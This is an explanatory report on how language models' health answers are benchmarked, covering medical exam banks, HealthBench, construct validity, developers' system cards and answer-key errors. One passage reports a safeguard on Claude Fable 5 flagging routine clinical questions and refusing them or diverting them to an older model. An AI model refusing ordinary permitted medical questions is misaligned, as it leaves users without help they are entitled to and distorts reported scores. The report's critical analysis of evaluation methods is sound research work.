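# Testing language models' health answers: what exam questions and safety benchmarks do and do not establish

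## What a health benchmark measures, and the claims built on it

A health benchmark is a fixed set of medical questions or conversations with a scoring rule. Developers run a language model (a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learns to write replies from large amounts of text) through the set and publish the score as evidence that the model handles health questions well. The score measures the model's performance on that set, but most readers want to know whether a person who types in a worrying symptom will get good advice and act on it.

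Many people now ask AI chatbots about their health. In a late June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). About 20% use them to understand lab results, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Worldwide, more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information, according to a count by its maker, OpenAI, reported in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Health is also the largest single subject, at about one conversation in ten, in Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of a year of ChatGPT conversations from a panel of US users.

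### One complaint in four forms

Take a man of 55 with chest pain. The man and his test items are inventions, but the four formats are all in use.

A multiple-choice exam item might read as follows. A 55-year-old smoker with high blood pressure arrives at an emergency department after 40 minutes of crushing chest pain that spreads to his left arm. He is sweating. His electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity, shows ST elevation in leads II, III and aVF. Is the best next step an antacid, an exercise test, another blood test in six hours, or immediate coronary angiography to find and open the blocked artery? A short patient description like this is called a vignette. Its writer has already supplied the history, the examination findings and the decisive test result, left out irrelevant details, and placed the right answer (angiography) among the four options. The model has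 to recognise a pattern and return a letter. Its accuracy is the share of items on which its letter matches the answer key.

In a written conversation, the man's wife might type that her husband, 55 and on blood pressure tablets, has had a tight chest since breakfast, that the tightness spread down his arm when he climbed the stairs, and that he thinks it is heartburn. The model has no answer options and no electrocardiogram, so it must judge the urgency and recommend a next step, called a disposition, such as self-care, a routine appointment or an ambulance. Physicians have written a rubric for the reply, a list of criteria with points attached. It might give 10 points for telling the couple to call an ambulance now and 4 for telling him not to drive himself, and deduct 8 for suggesting an antacid and a wait. A grader model, itself a language model, decides whether the reply meets each criterion.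 HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, uses weighted criteria like these. The wife has volunteered the age, the tablets, the arm and the stairs, but the model can't find out anything she left out, because nobody is there to answer its questions. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing also multiplied the odds of disagreement between the physicians judging the replies by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

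In a simulated-patient test, another language model plays the man, using a sheet of facts hidden from the model under test. He opens with "some discomfort in my chest" and mentions the arm, the sweating and his father's heart attack only if asked. The model under test now has to choose its questions and recognize when it has enough information to stop asking and send for an ambulance. The simulated patient is still easy to question because he knows every fact on the sheet, stays to the end and usually answers what he is asked.

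A real man of 55 may write "bad indigestion since last night what can i take" without giving his age or mentioning his chest or arm. He has already diagnosed himself, wrongly. Even a model that could pass any cardiology exam would have to ask for the missing details, and he may answer only some of its questions or close the window. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a release that lets US users connect their medical records. If he has done so, the model may have access to his age and prescriptions, but the records won't include last night's pain. After the conversation, he still has to decide whether to go to hospital.

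### From a score to a claim about patients

Anyone who moves from an exam score to the conclusion that a chatbot is good for patients makes five inferences, usually without listing them:

1. From the score to knowledge: the model chose the right letters because it knows the medicine.
2. From knowledge to free-text answers: a model that knows the medicine also writes a correct, complete and safe reply when it has no options to pick from.
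3. From good answers to good conversations: a model that replies well to a full description also draws that description out of someone who has not given it.
4. From good conversations to users' decisions: people understand the advice, believe it and act on it.
5. From decisions to health outcomes: people who act on the advice end up healthier than they otherwise would have been.

Each of these can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own evidence.

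The inference from score to knowledge looks the safest, but it has known weaknesses. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, lets the model score by recall. A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the top. It then no longer separates them, and a further point or two carries little information. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* that accuracy treats every question as equally informative, so 20 easy questions count for as much as 20 hard ones.

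Luo and colleagues turned instead to item response theory, a statistical method common in high-stakes testing of people. It assigns each model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The probability of a correct answer is then

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The larger *a* is, the more sharply the question separates models just above and just below that level. The researchers drew 1,100 questions from three exam-style question banks, 100 for each of 11 topics, and gave them to 71 models. Before fitting this formula, they checked whether the questions within a topic measured a single ability. Only 645 questions passed. In the topic "communication skills", only 31 of 100 did, so a plain percentage score on that topic is probably an average over several different things.

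The same data help show whether knowledge carries over to free-text answers. Luo and colleagues compared how models ranked on exam questions with how they ranked on other tests, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Tau between the exam questions and HealthBench was 0.55 across eight models, which means that, ignoring ties, both tests put about 77% of pairs in the same order. Tau was 0.51 for a medical safety test (14 models) and 0.46 for open-ended clinical questions (12 models). For summarising clinical notes it was −0.30, although with 14 models that could easily be chance.

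Exam knowledge seems to carry over fairly well to written answers. However, the full set of 71 models ranged from small to very large, and rankings agree more readily when models differ widely in ability than when they are a few near-equals at the top. A ranking also does not show how good the answers are, so the best of eight models may still omit the advice to call an ambulance.

Tests that reveal a case in stages provide the useful evidence on whether a model that answers questions well will also do well in a conversation. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, treat clinical reasoning as a different construct from answer correctness, and they describe an experiment that illustrates why. Rao and colleagues took 21 frontier models through 29 vignettes step by step. The models did best at the final diagnosis and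 at management, and worst at the early stage of listing possible explanations, where they tended to settle on a single one too soon. The man with "indigestion" starts his conversation at that early stage, with one explanation already suggested.

Transcripts alone can't show whether conversations with a chatbot change people's decisions. A man having a heart attack could read good advice to call an ambulance and still decide to wait until morning. The evidence has to come from studies with human users, such as the University of Oxford's randomised study, which gave members of the public medical scenarios and a chatbot to consult. Measuring health outcomes also requires following up actual patients, because a decision to go to hospital helps only someone who needs to be there and can get there. A chatbot that sent everyone with apparent indigestion to the emergency department would catch this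 man's heart attack, but it would also send many people who only had indigestion.

### Construct validity

The problem throughout this chain is one of construct validity, psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the ability or other trait it is supposed to measure. Psychologists can't measure depression directly, so they infer it from answers to a questionnaire, and they need evidence that the answers track depression and not, say, poor sleep. "Medical knowledge" and "clinical reasoning" in a language model are also constructs that have to be inferred from answers. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score can be irrelevant or misleading.

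Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that medical benchmarks should be validated as psychological tests are. They found that 60% of the 100 most-cited papers on medical language models from the preceding five years assessed models on public benchmarks made from medical exams. Researchers have refined those exams over decades and have studied whether human candidates' scores predict later professional performance. The exams plausibly work as a proxy for that performance because a person who can answer the questions has usually learned much else along the way, such as how to take a history. Alaa and colleagues' central argument, which does not depend on how high the models score, is that there is no compelling reason to assume the exams serve the same purpose for a language model.

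They propose to gather evidence under the classical headings of test theory. Criterion validity concerns whether success on the benchmark predicts success on real cases. Content validity concerns how fully a test covers what it is meant to measure. A well-known depression questionnaire, for instance, fully covered six of the nine diagnostic criteria of its day, covered two in part and left out agitation. Construct validity in the narrow sense concerns why scores differ. If the benchmark measures what it should, models should rank in the same order on other measures of the same skill. Modern theorists treat all of this as evidence for construct validity in the broad sense.

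Alaa and colleagues then tried the procedure on MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. They converted the correct answer to each question, a drug or a diagnosis, into a standard medical code and used it to search the records of a large academic medical centre for ten physicians' notes that listed the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". This matched each exam question to ten real patients whose care depended on the same piece of knowledge. The key quantity is α, the probability that a model is right on a matched patient if it was right on the exam question. For a perfectly predictive benchmark, α would be close to 100%.

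| Model | Accuracy on MedQA | Accuracy on matched patients | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

For GPT-4, a correct exam answer raised the expected accuracy on matching patients by one percentage point, from 28% to 29%. Alaa and colleagues conclude that this expected accuracy, α, offers little improvement over a model's overall accuracy on the records. That conclusion fits GPT-4 and Chimera Llama better than the other five models, which gained 8 to 14 points. The two tests also ranked the models differently. Llama 3 came sixth of seven on the exam and first on the patients. Of the 21 pairs of models, the tests put nine in the same order and eleven in opposite orders, with one tie.

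The experiment was a proof of concept and had limitations. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowers its figure for reasons that may have little to do with medicine. Two patients with the same diagnosis code can be quite different, and Alaa and colleagues concede that a better measure of clinical similarity might change the result. The models are also several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, though the method can still be applied to them.

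They found that MedQA emphasizes diagnosis over treatment, and that real notes contain many more medical concepts than the trimmed vignettes do. Physicians' notes are the right comparison for a tool that physicians use, but what a public chatbot has to handle would be closer to the health conversations people have with Microsoft's Copilot. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 500,000 of these conversations into 12 categories of intent.

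Some researchers want to abandon static benchmarks because medicine changes, because the effect on clinical decisions is what counts, or because simulated conversations are closer to practice. Alaa and colleagues reply that a simulation is also a constructed test whose validity must be established, and that most researchers have no health system in which to embed a model. They propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish a validation score, without releasing any patient data. This would help a lot in showing how well exam questions represent hospital cases, but it would help less with lay users, because hospitals have no record of people who treat their symptoms at home and never come in.

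How often do benchmark makers supply evidence of this kind? Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, audited 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria, one of which was whether scores correlate with real-world clinical performance. A language model suggested preliminary scores, and three researchers with experience in clinical informatics checked and corrected them. Exactly one benchmark (2%) offered empirical evidence of such a correlation, and Chen and colleagues call that evidence preliminary. Another 28 (53%) discussed the link only in theory, and 45% did not address it. (The percentages fit a total of 53 benchmarks better than 56, which hardly alters the picture.)

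The audit scored published documentation and gave a zero where information was missing, so it measures what benchmark makers have documented. Some of the other benchmarks may well track clinical performance even though no one has checked. The paper gives two different counts of how many benchmarks address contamination. According to the main text, 49 of the 56 benchmarks fail to address it, while according to the appendix, 45% never mention it and only 7% both look for it and deal with it.

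Chen and colleagues tried, on a small scale, to fill the gap by comparing three benchmarks with 100 published clinical challenge cases. All three correlated with the cases at 0.93 or higher, including the one that did worst of the three in the audit. But each correlation uses only three models, and a figure that high is easy to get with three data points.

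## What AI developers test and publish before a release

When an AI company releases a language model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and which safeguards it added. The cards from OpenAI and from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, include health scores. Both companies mostly test their own models, choose the settings and decide which settings to disclose, so the scores need careful reading.

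### From exam scores to conversations

Developers first cited exam scores as evidence of their models' medical knowledge. Late in 2022 Google's Med-PaLM, a language model adapted to medicine, answered 67.2% of MedQA questions correctly, compared with a pass mark of about 60% for the US licensing exam. A few months later Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had beaten the pass mark by more than 20 points, and Google's Med-PaLM 2 soon reached 86.5%. By September 2026 a model from OpenEvidence, a company that makes AI tools for clinicians, had scored 100% (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*), leaving no room for improvement.

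In 2025, OpenAI moved to written conversations with HealthBench, which could distinguish between models when exams no longer could. GPT-4o, from August 2024, scored 0.32 and the later o3 scored 0.60, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The headline refers to the newest models' replies outscoring replies written by physicians. OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they treat patients.

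Anthropic at first reported a different kind of test. It said Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92.3% on MedAgentBench, one of several simulations of medical work in which the model acts as an agent, according to AI News' *Anthropic launches HIPAA-ready Claude agents and tools for healthcare and life sciences*. By July 2026 Anthropic was also reporting HealthBench results.

The latest tests simulate the user as well. In OpenAI's system cards, these simulations cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but not chest pain or any other physical complaint. The published evidence on physical complaints therefore still comes from conversations whose earlier turns are fixed.

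Some developers still publish exam scores. Google did so for MedGemma, its family of open models for developers of medical software, and the largest text model scored 87.7% on MedQA in 2025. *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026) reported that a successor, MedGemma 2, followed in December 2026, trained to parse health records and medical literature. An advantage of exam scores is that a multiple-choice test needs no grader model, so two teams that run the same questions with the same settings should get nearly the same score.

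### What the health sections contain

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports scores on HealthBench, two of its subsets and HealthBench Professional, a newer test of tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, also covers HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, and puts the tests on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating in a separate chapter on safeguards. Both companies have since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the two cards are better evidence of how the companies report results than of which company's models now score higher.

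The comparison includes a third card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), because it sets out OpenAI's policy on test settings. The card accompanied new versions of two models, Sol and the smaller Luna, for use in ChatGPT. The table lists what the three cards disclose about the HealthBench runs.

| Setting | GPT-5.6, August (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
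| Reasoning effort | General policy only | Not stated | Highest |
| Grader model | Not stated | Not stated | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Web search and other tools | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| System prompt | Not stated | Not stated | None customised |
| Runs averaged | Not stated | Not stated | 5 |
| Margin of error | Not stated | Not stated | 95% confidence interval |
| Adjustment for answer length | Yes, with mean lengths | Yes, with mean lengths | Yes |

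Anthropic discloses more here, though its test conditions differ quite a bit from what the public gets. The Claude app has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before the user's first message, and this can matter a good deal for health. When Anthropic tested two earlier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found that they had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with these and some child-safety problems by rewriting the app's system prompt. A person who uses the same model through another company's software, without that prompt, may not get the benefit.

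Product features can also raise a score. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional*, a page that collects published results, lists ChatGPT for Clinicians at 59 and the base model GPT-5.4 at 48.1, both from OpenAI's own paper. If the product ran on GPT-5.4, its added features raised the score by about 11 points.

OpenAI tests its models for disallowed content without the system-level safeguards that are in place when people use them, because it wants to know how the model behaves by itself. Anthropic includes safeguards in every test unless it specifies otherwise. Either convention is acceptable, but readers need to know which one applies, and OpenAI doesn't specify in its HealthBench sections whether safeguards were included.

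OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, the level above which score differences reflect grading error and expert disagreement more than quality, and it recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking the best models. In OpenAI's internal testing, gains on HealthBench Professional better predicted gains on other tests. The Professional version may well be the right choice for measuring progress, but it is less helpful for judging answers to members of the public, such as the man with "indigestion", because its 525 conversations are physicians' own, about consultations, paperwork and research.

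*Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* of a dedicated Google health agent. In the study, the agent did better than Gemini, Google's general model, on personal health tasks, but 17% of its summaries had safety gaps. A rate like this is in one respect easier to interpret than a rubric score, because it is the share of summaries with a gap. How worrying 17% is depends on what the researchers counted as a gap.

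### Reasoning effort

Current models can work through a problem in a long internal chain of thought before they reply. A setting, usually called reasoning effort, controls how long they spend on it. More effort tends to produce better answers, but it's slower and costs more, so many everyday replies are produced at a low setting.

OpenAI's stated policy in the August card is to run safety tests at the lowest effort available in the product, which reflects "the vast majority of usage", and capability tests at the highest, which gives an upper bound. The health section doesn't make clear which level applies to the health tests. Either could fit the policy, because OpenAI describes HealthBench as a test of "health performance and safety" and HealthBench Professional as a test of "capability and safety".

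The August card compares the new models with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, which are built for quick replies, and this suggests that the new models were tested at a low effort setting. It gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 54.0 on HealthBench Professional, while the GPT-6 Astra card, published four weeks later, gives "gpt-5.6-sol" 60.5. The two cards' scores on HealthBench itself are closer, at 55.0 and 57.0. OpenAI had two versions of Sol in use, one from July and one from August, so the cards may describe different models, different effort settings or both. The 6.5-point gap on HealthBench Professional is larger than Astra's 4.2-point improvement over Sol in the later card. A reader who used the earlier Sol score would conclude that Astra had improved by more than ten points.

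The same ambiguity affects claims about the products people use. OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that GPT-5.5 Instant performs about as well on health as the company's frontier models. According to the two models' cards, Instant trails the full GPT-5.5 by 5 points on HealthBench (51.4 against 56.5) and by 13 on HealthBench Professional (38.4 against 51.8). The claim may be fair for HealthBench, but it hardly fits HealthBench Professional. This comparison is rough because the scores come from two reports whose settings may differ.

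For a member of the public, the lowest effort setting is more relevant than the maximum, which shows what the model can do for someone who selects that setting and waits. The August release gave subscribers on the paid Plus and Pro plans a slider for effort, while users on the free plan got a new default model for everyday chats. Someone who asks about chest pain on a free account is unlikely to get the conditions under which Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 or those OpenAI uses to look for an upper bound.

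### The correction of 22 September 2026

On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench values "to correct for a misconfiguration in the previous evaluations". The note does not explain the misconfiguration, and the corrected table shows only the new values, so readers of the current card cannot tell whether the error had made the model look better or worse.

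OpenAI changed only GPT-6 Astra's values, so anyone who compared the model with its predecessors during those 19 days was using incorrect values for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "a major advance" for health, science and mathematics. The corrected gain over GPT-5.6 Sol is 1.3 points on HealthBench and 4.2 on HealthBench Professional. With gains of that size, even a small fault in the set-up could change the conclusion.

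One error is no evidence of bad faith, and a dated correction is much better than a silent one. But OpenAI created HealthBench and knows it better than anyone else, and it still published results from a faulty run. Outsiders had little chance of catching the error because the card doesn't give the settings they would need to repeat the run.

Anyone can run the test with the UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench*, an open implementation whose options include the grader's instructions, its temperature (how much randomness goes into its output) and the maximum length of its verdicts. For an independent check to be informative, however, the developer needs to disclose its own settings. If an outside team had used the implementation in early September and got a different score for GPT-6 Astra, it could not have said, without OpenAI's settings, whether OpenAI had made a mistake or had run the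 model at another effort level.

### Comparing scores from different reports

The cards for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra came out about six weeks apart and include the same two benchmarks, so they seem easy to compare.

| Model | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.1 | 57.8 | 73.4 | 59.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

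Claude is ahead on both raw scores and GPT-6 Astra on both adjusted ones. The adjustment exists because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a rubric's criteria, whether or not the extra text helps anyone. OpenAI's formula for HealthBench Professional is

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (*L* − 2,000) / 500,

where *L* is the mean length of the answers in characters. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so it loses 3.5 points. Claude Opus 5 loses 13.6. If Anthropic applied the same rate, as it appears to have done, Claude's answers averaged about 6,600 characters, roughly twice as long. HealthBench has a steeper rate of 2.99, and there GPT-6 Astra gains 1.4 points because its answers fall below 2,000 characters.

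The length-adjusted scores are probably the better guide to which model gives ordinary users better health answers, because those users may not read a thousand words. But OpenAI estimated the adjustment rates by running its own models at different levels of wordiness, and the extra text in a Claude answer may be more or less useful than the extra text in a GPT answer. Length also may not be the right thing to correct for. In Stanford HAI's *MedArena*, which ranks models by which answers its users prefer, longer answers won more often, but length no longer mattered once the researchers accounted for other features of style, while bold text and lists did.

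Even if the length question were settled, the other test settings would still make the scores hard to compare. Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader, OpenAI doesn't name its grader, and changing the grader alone can change scores. Given these uncertainties, the half-point difference on adjusted HealthBench is far too small to show a real difference between the models. The five-point difference on adjusted HealthBench Professional might be real, but the two cards can't establish that.

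Scores from a single company can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's 2025 report on the gpt-oss models lists o3 at 59.8 on HealthBench, higher than the raw 56.9 that GPT-6 Astra scored more than a year later. This doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's health answers have got worse, because a difference in answer length, the grader or some other setting could also explain o3's lead. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the older GPT-5.5 also has a higher raw score (58.4), but its answers are about 550 characters longer, and GPT-6 Astra leads once the scores are adjusted for length. OpenAI warns that the policies, graders and datasets for its safety tests change, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. The warning seems to apply just as well to health.

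Sometimes it is unclear which model answered a test question. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 stopped flagged prompts from reaching it. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Through the programming interface, which most testers use, the tester received a refusal and could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8. According to Noqta's *Anthropic Fixes Claude Fable 5's Biology Safeguards* (2026), the biology safeguard flagged routine clinical questions, and an update in August 2026 cut such diversions by about 85%. A health score for Fable 5 from before that update could therefore be partly a score for Opus 4.8 or partly a count of refusals.

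Outside testers avoid some of these problems by running every model themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points and lists the effort level and fallback rule next to the model's name. A different version of the index gives Claude Opus 5.5 61 points and GPT-6 Astra 52. Scores can be compared within a version, but the same model's score can differ by three points between versions.

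The index also measures different things from HealthBench. Health knowledge counts for 25%, and most of the rest comes from office-type work, using software tools and reasoning over long patient records. On the long-records test, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the most complete answers (64.8%), while GPT-6.2 Sol led on accuracy (98.9%). A hospital worried mainly about missed details could reasonably choose a different model from one worried mainly about false statements.

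### Tests made of hard cases

Developers build many of their safety tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI says it built its simulated mental-health conversations this way and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use. It gives a similar warning about its factual tests, some of which use conversations that users had flagged as containing errors.

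A test built from one model's failures can exaggerate both how often that model fails and how much the next model improves. Suppose a model fails in one of every 1,000 conversations about medicines, and its developer collects 500 of those failures into a test. The model would score close to 0% on the test, although it does well in 99.9% of ordinary conversations. A new model that fails just as often, but in different conversations, would score about 99.9% on the same test without being any better overall. The effect will be smaller in practice because real models share many of their weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges this problem for one of its tests of deliberate attacks, where it expected older models to score low because it had designed the attacks to defeat them.

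The opposite mistake is to read a very high score as a rate of safe use. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, used the phrase "99% Clinical Safety Benchmarks" in the headline announcing OpenAI's November 2026 release for healthcare organisations. Whether 99% is reassuring depends on which conversations were tested, who judged them and how serious the failures in the remaining 1% were.

Results from hard tests and live use can also conflict. In the August card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but trials with actual users showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate the discrepancy. The simulation may have exaggerated a weakness that seldom matters, or the user trials may have been too small to detect a rare failure.

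## Medical exam questions

Exam questions are a convenient test for language models because examiners have already written thousands of them, each with a right answer, and a program can mark a model's replies in minutes. Researchers collect the questions in banks, and most comparisons use the same few banks.

### Where the questions come from

MedQA is the best-known set of medical exam questions. Its usual test set has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Each describes one patient and asks for a diagnosis or the next step in care. MedMCQA comes from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. Its questions are shorter and mostly ask for a single fact from one of 21 subjects. The answers to its official test set are secret, and researchers must submit their model's answers to a leaderboard to have them marked, so many use a second set with published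 answers.

In PubMedQA, which isn't an exam, the model gets the abstract of a published study and uses it to answer the study's research question with yes, no or maybe. MedBullets has about 300 patient cases, all posted online since April 2022, for students preparing for the later stages of the US exam.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on all four banks in September 2026. The table uses the same human figures as *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2024), an earlier evaluation on three of the banks.

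| Bank | Options | Questions used | Lowest model | Highest model | Human expert | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 4 | 1,273 | 67.5% | 94.7% | 87% | 60% |
| MedMCQA | 4 | 1,000 | 58.4% | 83.8% | 90% | 50% |
| PubMedQA | yes, no, maybe | 500 | 74.8% | 81.6% | 78% | none |
| MedBullets | 4 | 303 | 57.4% | 89.1% | none | none |

As scores on the older banks rose, researchers started to build harder ones. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*, began with 37,543 questions from textbooks, licensing exams and the board exams of 17 specialties, and kept 4,460, a little over half of them without images. Most of the others were too easy, either for people or for models. To judge how hard a question was for people, they used the Brier score,

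B = (1/*N*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)²,

where *N* is the number of options, *y*ᵢ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the share of examinees who chose option *i*. If 70% of examinees choose the right one of four options and 10% choose each of the others, B is 0.03. If only 40% choose the right one and 20% each of the others, B is 0.12, so a higher score means a harder question.

Zuo and colleagues also had eight models try the questions. The weaker models attempted each question four times, and the researchers removed it if any of these models got it right every time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reworded the remaining questions and added wrong options so that each text question had ten options in total, and licensed physicians checked the results. In early 2025, GPT-4o scored 30.4% on the text questions, where random guessing would score 10%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 44.7%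 on a sample of a tenth of them.

Medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams averaged 42.6%, but this score should be compared cautiously with the models' scores. The students and trainees answered the original versions of the questions, and Zuo and colleagues had selected the questions partly because people got them wrong. This selection lowered the human average, as well as the scores of the models used for filtering.

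Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on a range of question banks in *Medmarks*. The mean score was 78% on MedQA, 66% on MedMCQA and about 24% on MedXpertQA. Many of the models were small and the newest were from the GPT-5.2 generation, so these averages show how hard the banks are relative to each other, but not what the best current models can do. They also illustrate Luo and colleagues' point that 70% on MedQA and 70% on MedXpertQA reflect quite different levels of ability.

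Marking multiple-choice answers against a key leaves some room for error. Warner and colleagues noticed that models were losing marks for correct answers in the wrong format. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when asked for a short answer. Warner's team wrote a marking function that also accepts the text of the correct option, whereas Luo and colleagues counted anything other than a single letter as a failure.

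The wording of the instruction can matter much more. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, found that models tended to copy the sample answer that an earlier team had included in the instruction to show the format. When they removed it and, where possible, restricted the models to valid answers, average accuracy rose from 42.9% to 63.1% for the small Qwen3.5-9B and from 16.8% to 55.8% for Meditron3-70B, a medical model. The accuracy of the best model in the study hardly changed (75.8% before, 75.1% after), so this is mainly a problem for comparisons that include weaker models.

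### How precise a score is

All fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested passed the 60% mark on MedQA, and ten beat GPT-4's 2023 score of 86.1%. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied for first at 94.7%, answering 1,205 of the 1,273 questions correctly. Neither was the strongest model available, and the study included no Claude or Gemini model, so the best models of late 2026 can probably do better. Models have also scored highly on Japan's national exam, as well as the US one. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese exam, with no significant differences between them.

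If the 1,273 MedQA questions are a random sample of the questions examiners might have set, the 95% interval around a score *p* on *n* questions is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For *p* = 0.947 and *n* = 1,273, the square root is 0.0063 and the margin is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points either way. Nananukul and Kejriwal used a method that accounts for the score being close to 100% and got almost the same interval, 93.3% to 95.8%. A score of 89.1% on the 303 MedBullets questions has a margin of about 3.5 points.

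The four leading models are only nine questions apart on MedQA, so their order could easily change with a different set of questions. A larger bank would help, but halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions, and many of them wouldn't distinguish the models. For example, twelve models (a smaller and a larger one from each of six companies) all correctly answered the same 1,448 of the 3,076 questions in the four banks, or 47%.

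The formula accounts only for chance variation in which questions were chosen. It does not account for the effects of the instructions given to the model or how its answers were marked, and it assumes the answer key is correct.

### Wrong answer keys

All twelve models missed the same 107 questions, 3.5% of the total. On 94 of these, at least eight of the twelve chose the same option. Independent mistakes would rarely agree this often, so either the models share a misconception or something is wrong with the question or its answer key.

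Some questions are plainly defective. One refers to a figure that isn't in the dataset, and in another, typos have garbled the option marked as correct. Other questions depend on interpretation. A PubMedQA item asks whether the Barthel index, a scale of everyday abilities, is an adequate measure of stroke outcome on its own. The answer marked as correct is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no".

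Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the answer keys for 612 questions without showing it the twelve models' answers. Claude answered each question before judging its key, and a second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined every objection.

| Questions | Audited | Key wrong or outdated | Ambiguous, or another answer equally defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 19 | 46 |
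| Four leading models disagree | 445 | 6 | 54 |
| Random sample of those all twelve solved | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Removing all 125 doubtful questions raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. Wrong answer keys therefore have little effect on comparisons between models whose scores are far apart. They matter more among the top models, because a two-point improvement is no larger than the error in the keys.

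The audit is limited because Claude learned from much the same text as the other models and may share their misconceptions. Clinicians haven't reviewed the flagged questions. The clean result for the 60 solved questions is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the audit would miss an answer key that was wrong in the same way as the models. There is some evidence from human experts that defective questions are common. Six medical experts who marked free-text answers for Lasik and colleagues rejected the question itself in 167 of 1,200 judgements, usually as poor or outdated. However, the answer options had been removed from those questions, which may have made some of them unclear.

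The problem is worse in some question banks than in others. The questions that all twelve models missed made up 0.9% of MedQA (12 questions), 4.8% of MedMCQA and 8.4% of PubMedQA. Scores on PubMedQA may well have reached the noise ceiling at a little over 80%. The best score in 2026 was 81.6%, compared with GPT-4's 81.2% in 2023. Llama 3.1 8B, which came last on the other three banks, scored 77.8% on PubMedQA, higher than the far larger DeepSeek V4 Pro at 76.0%.

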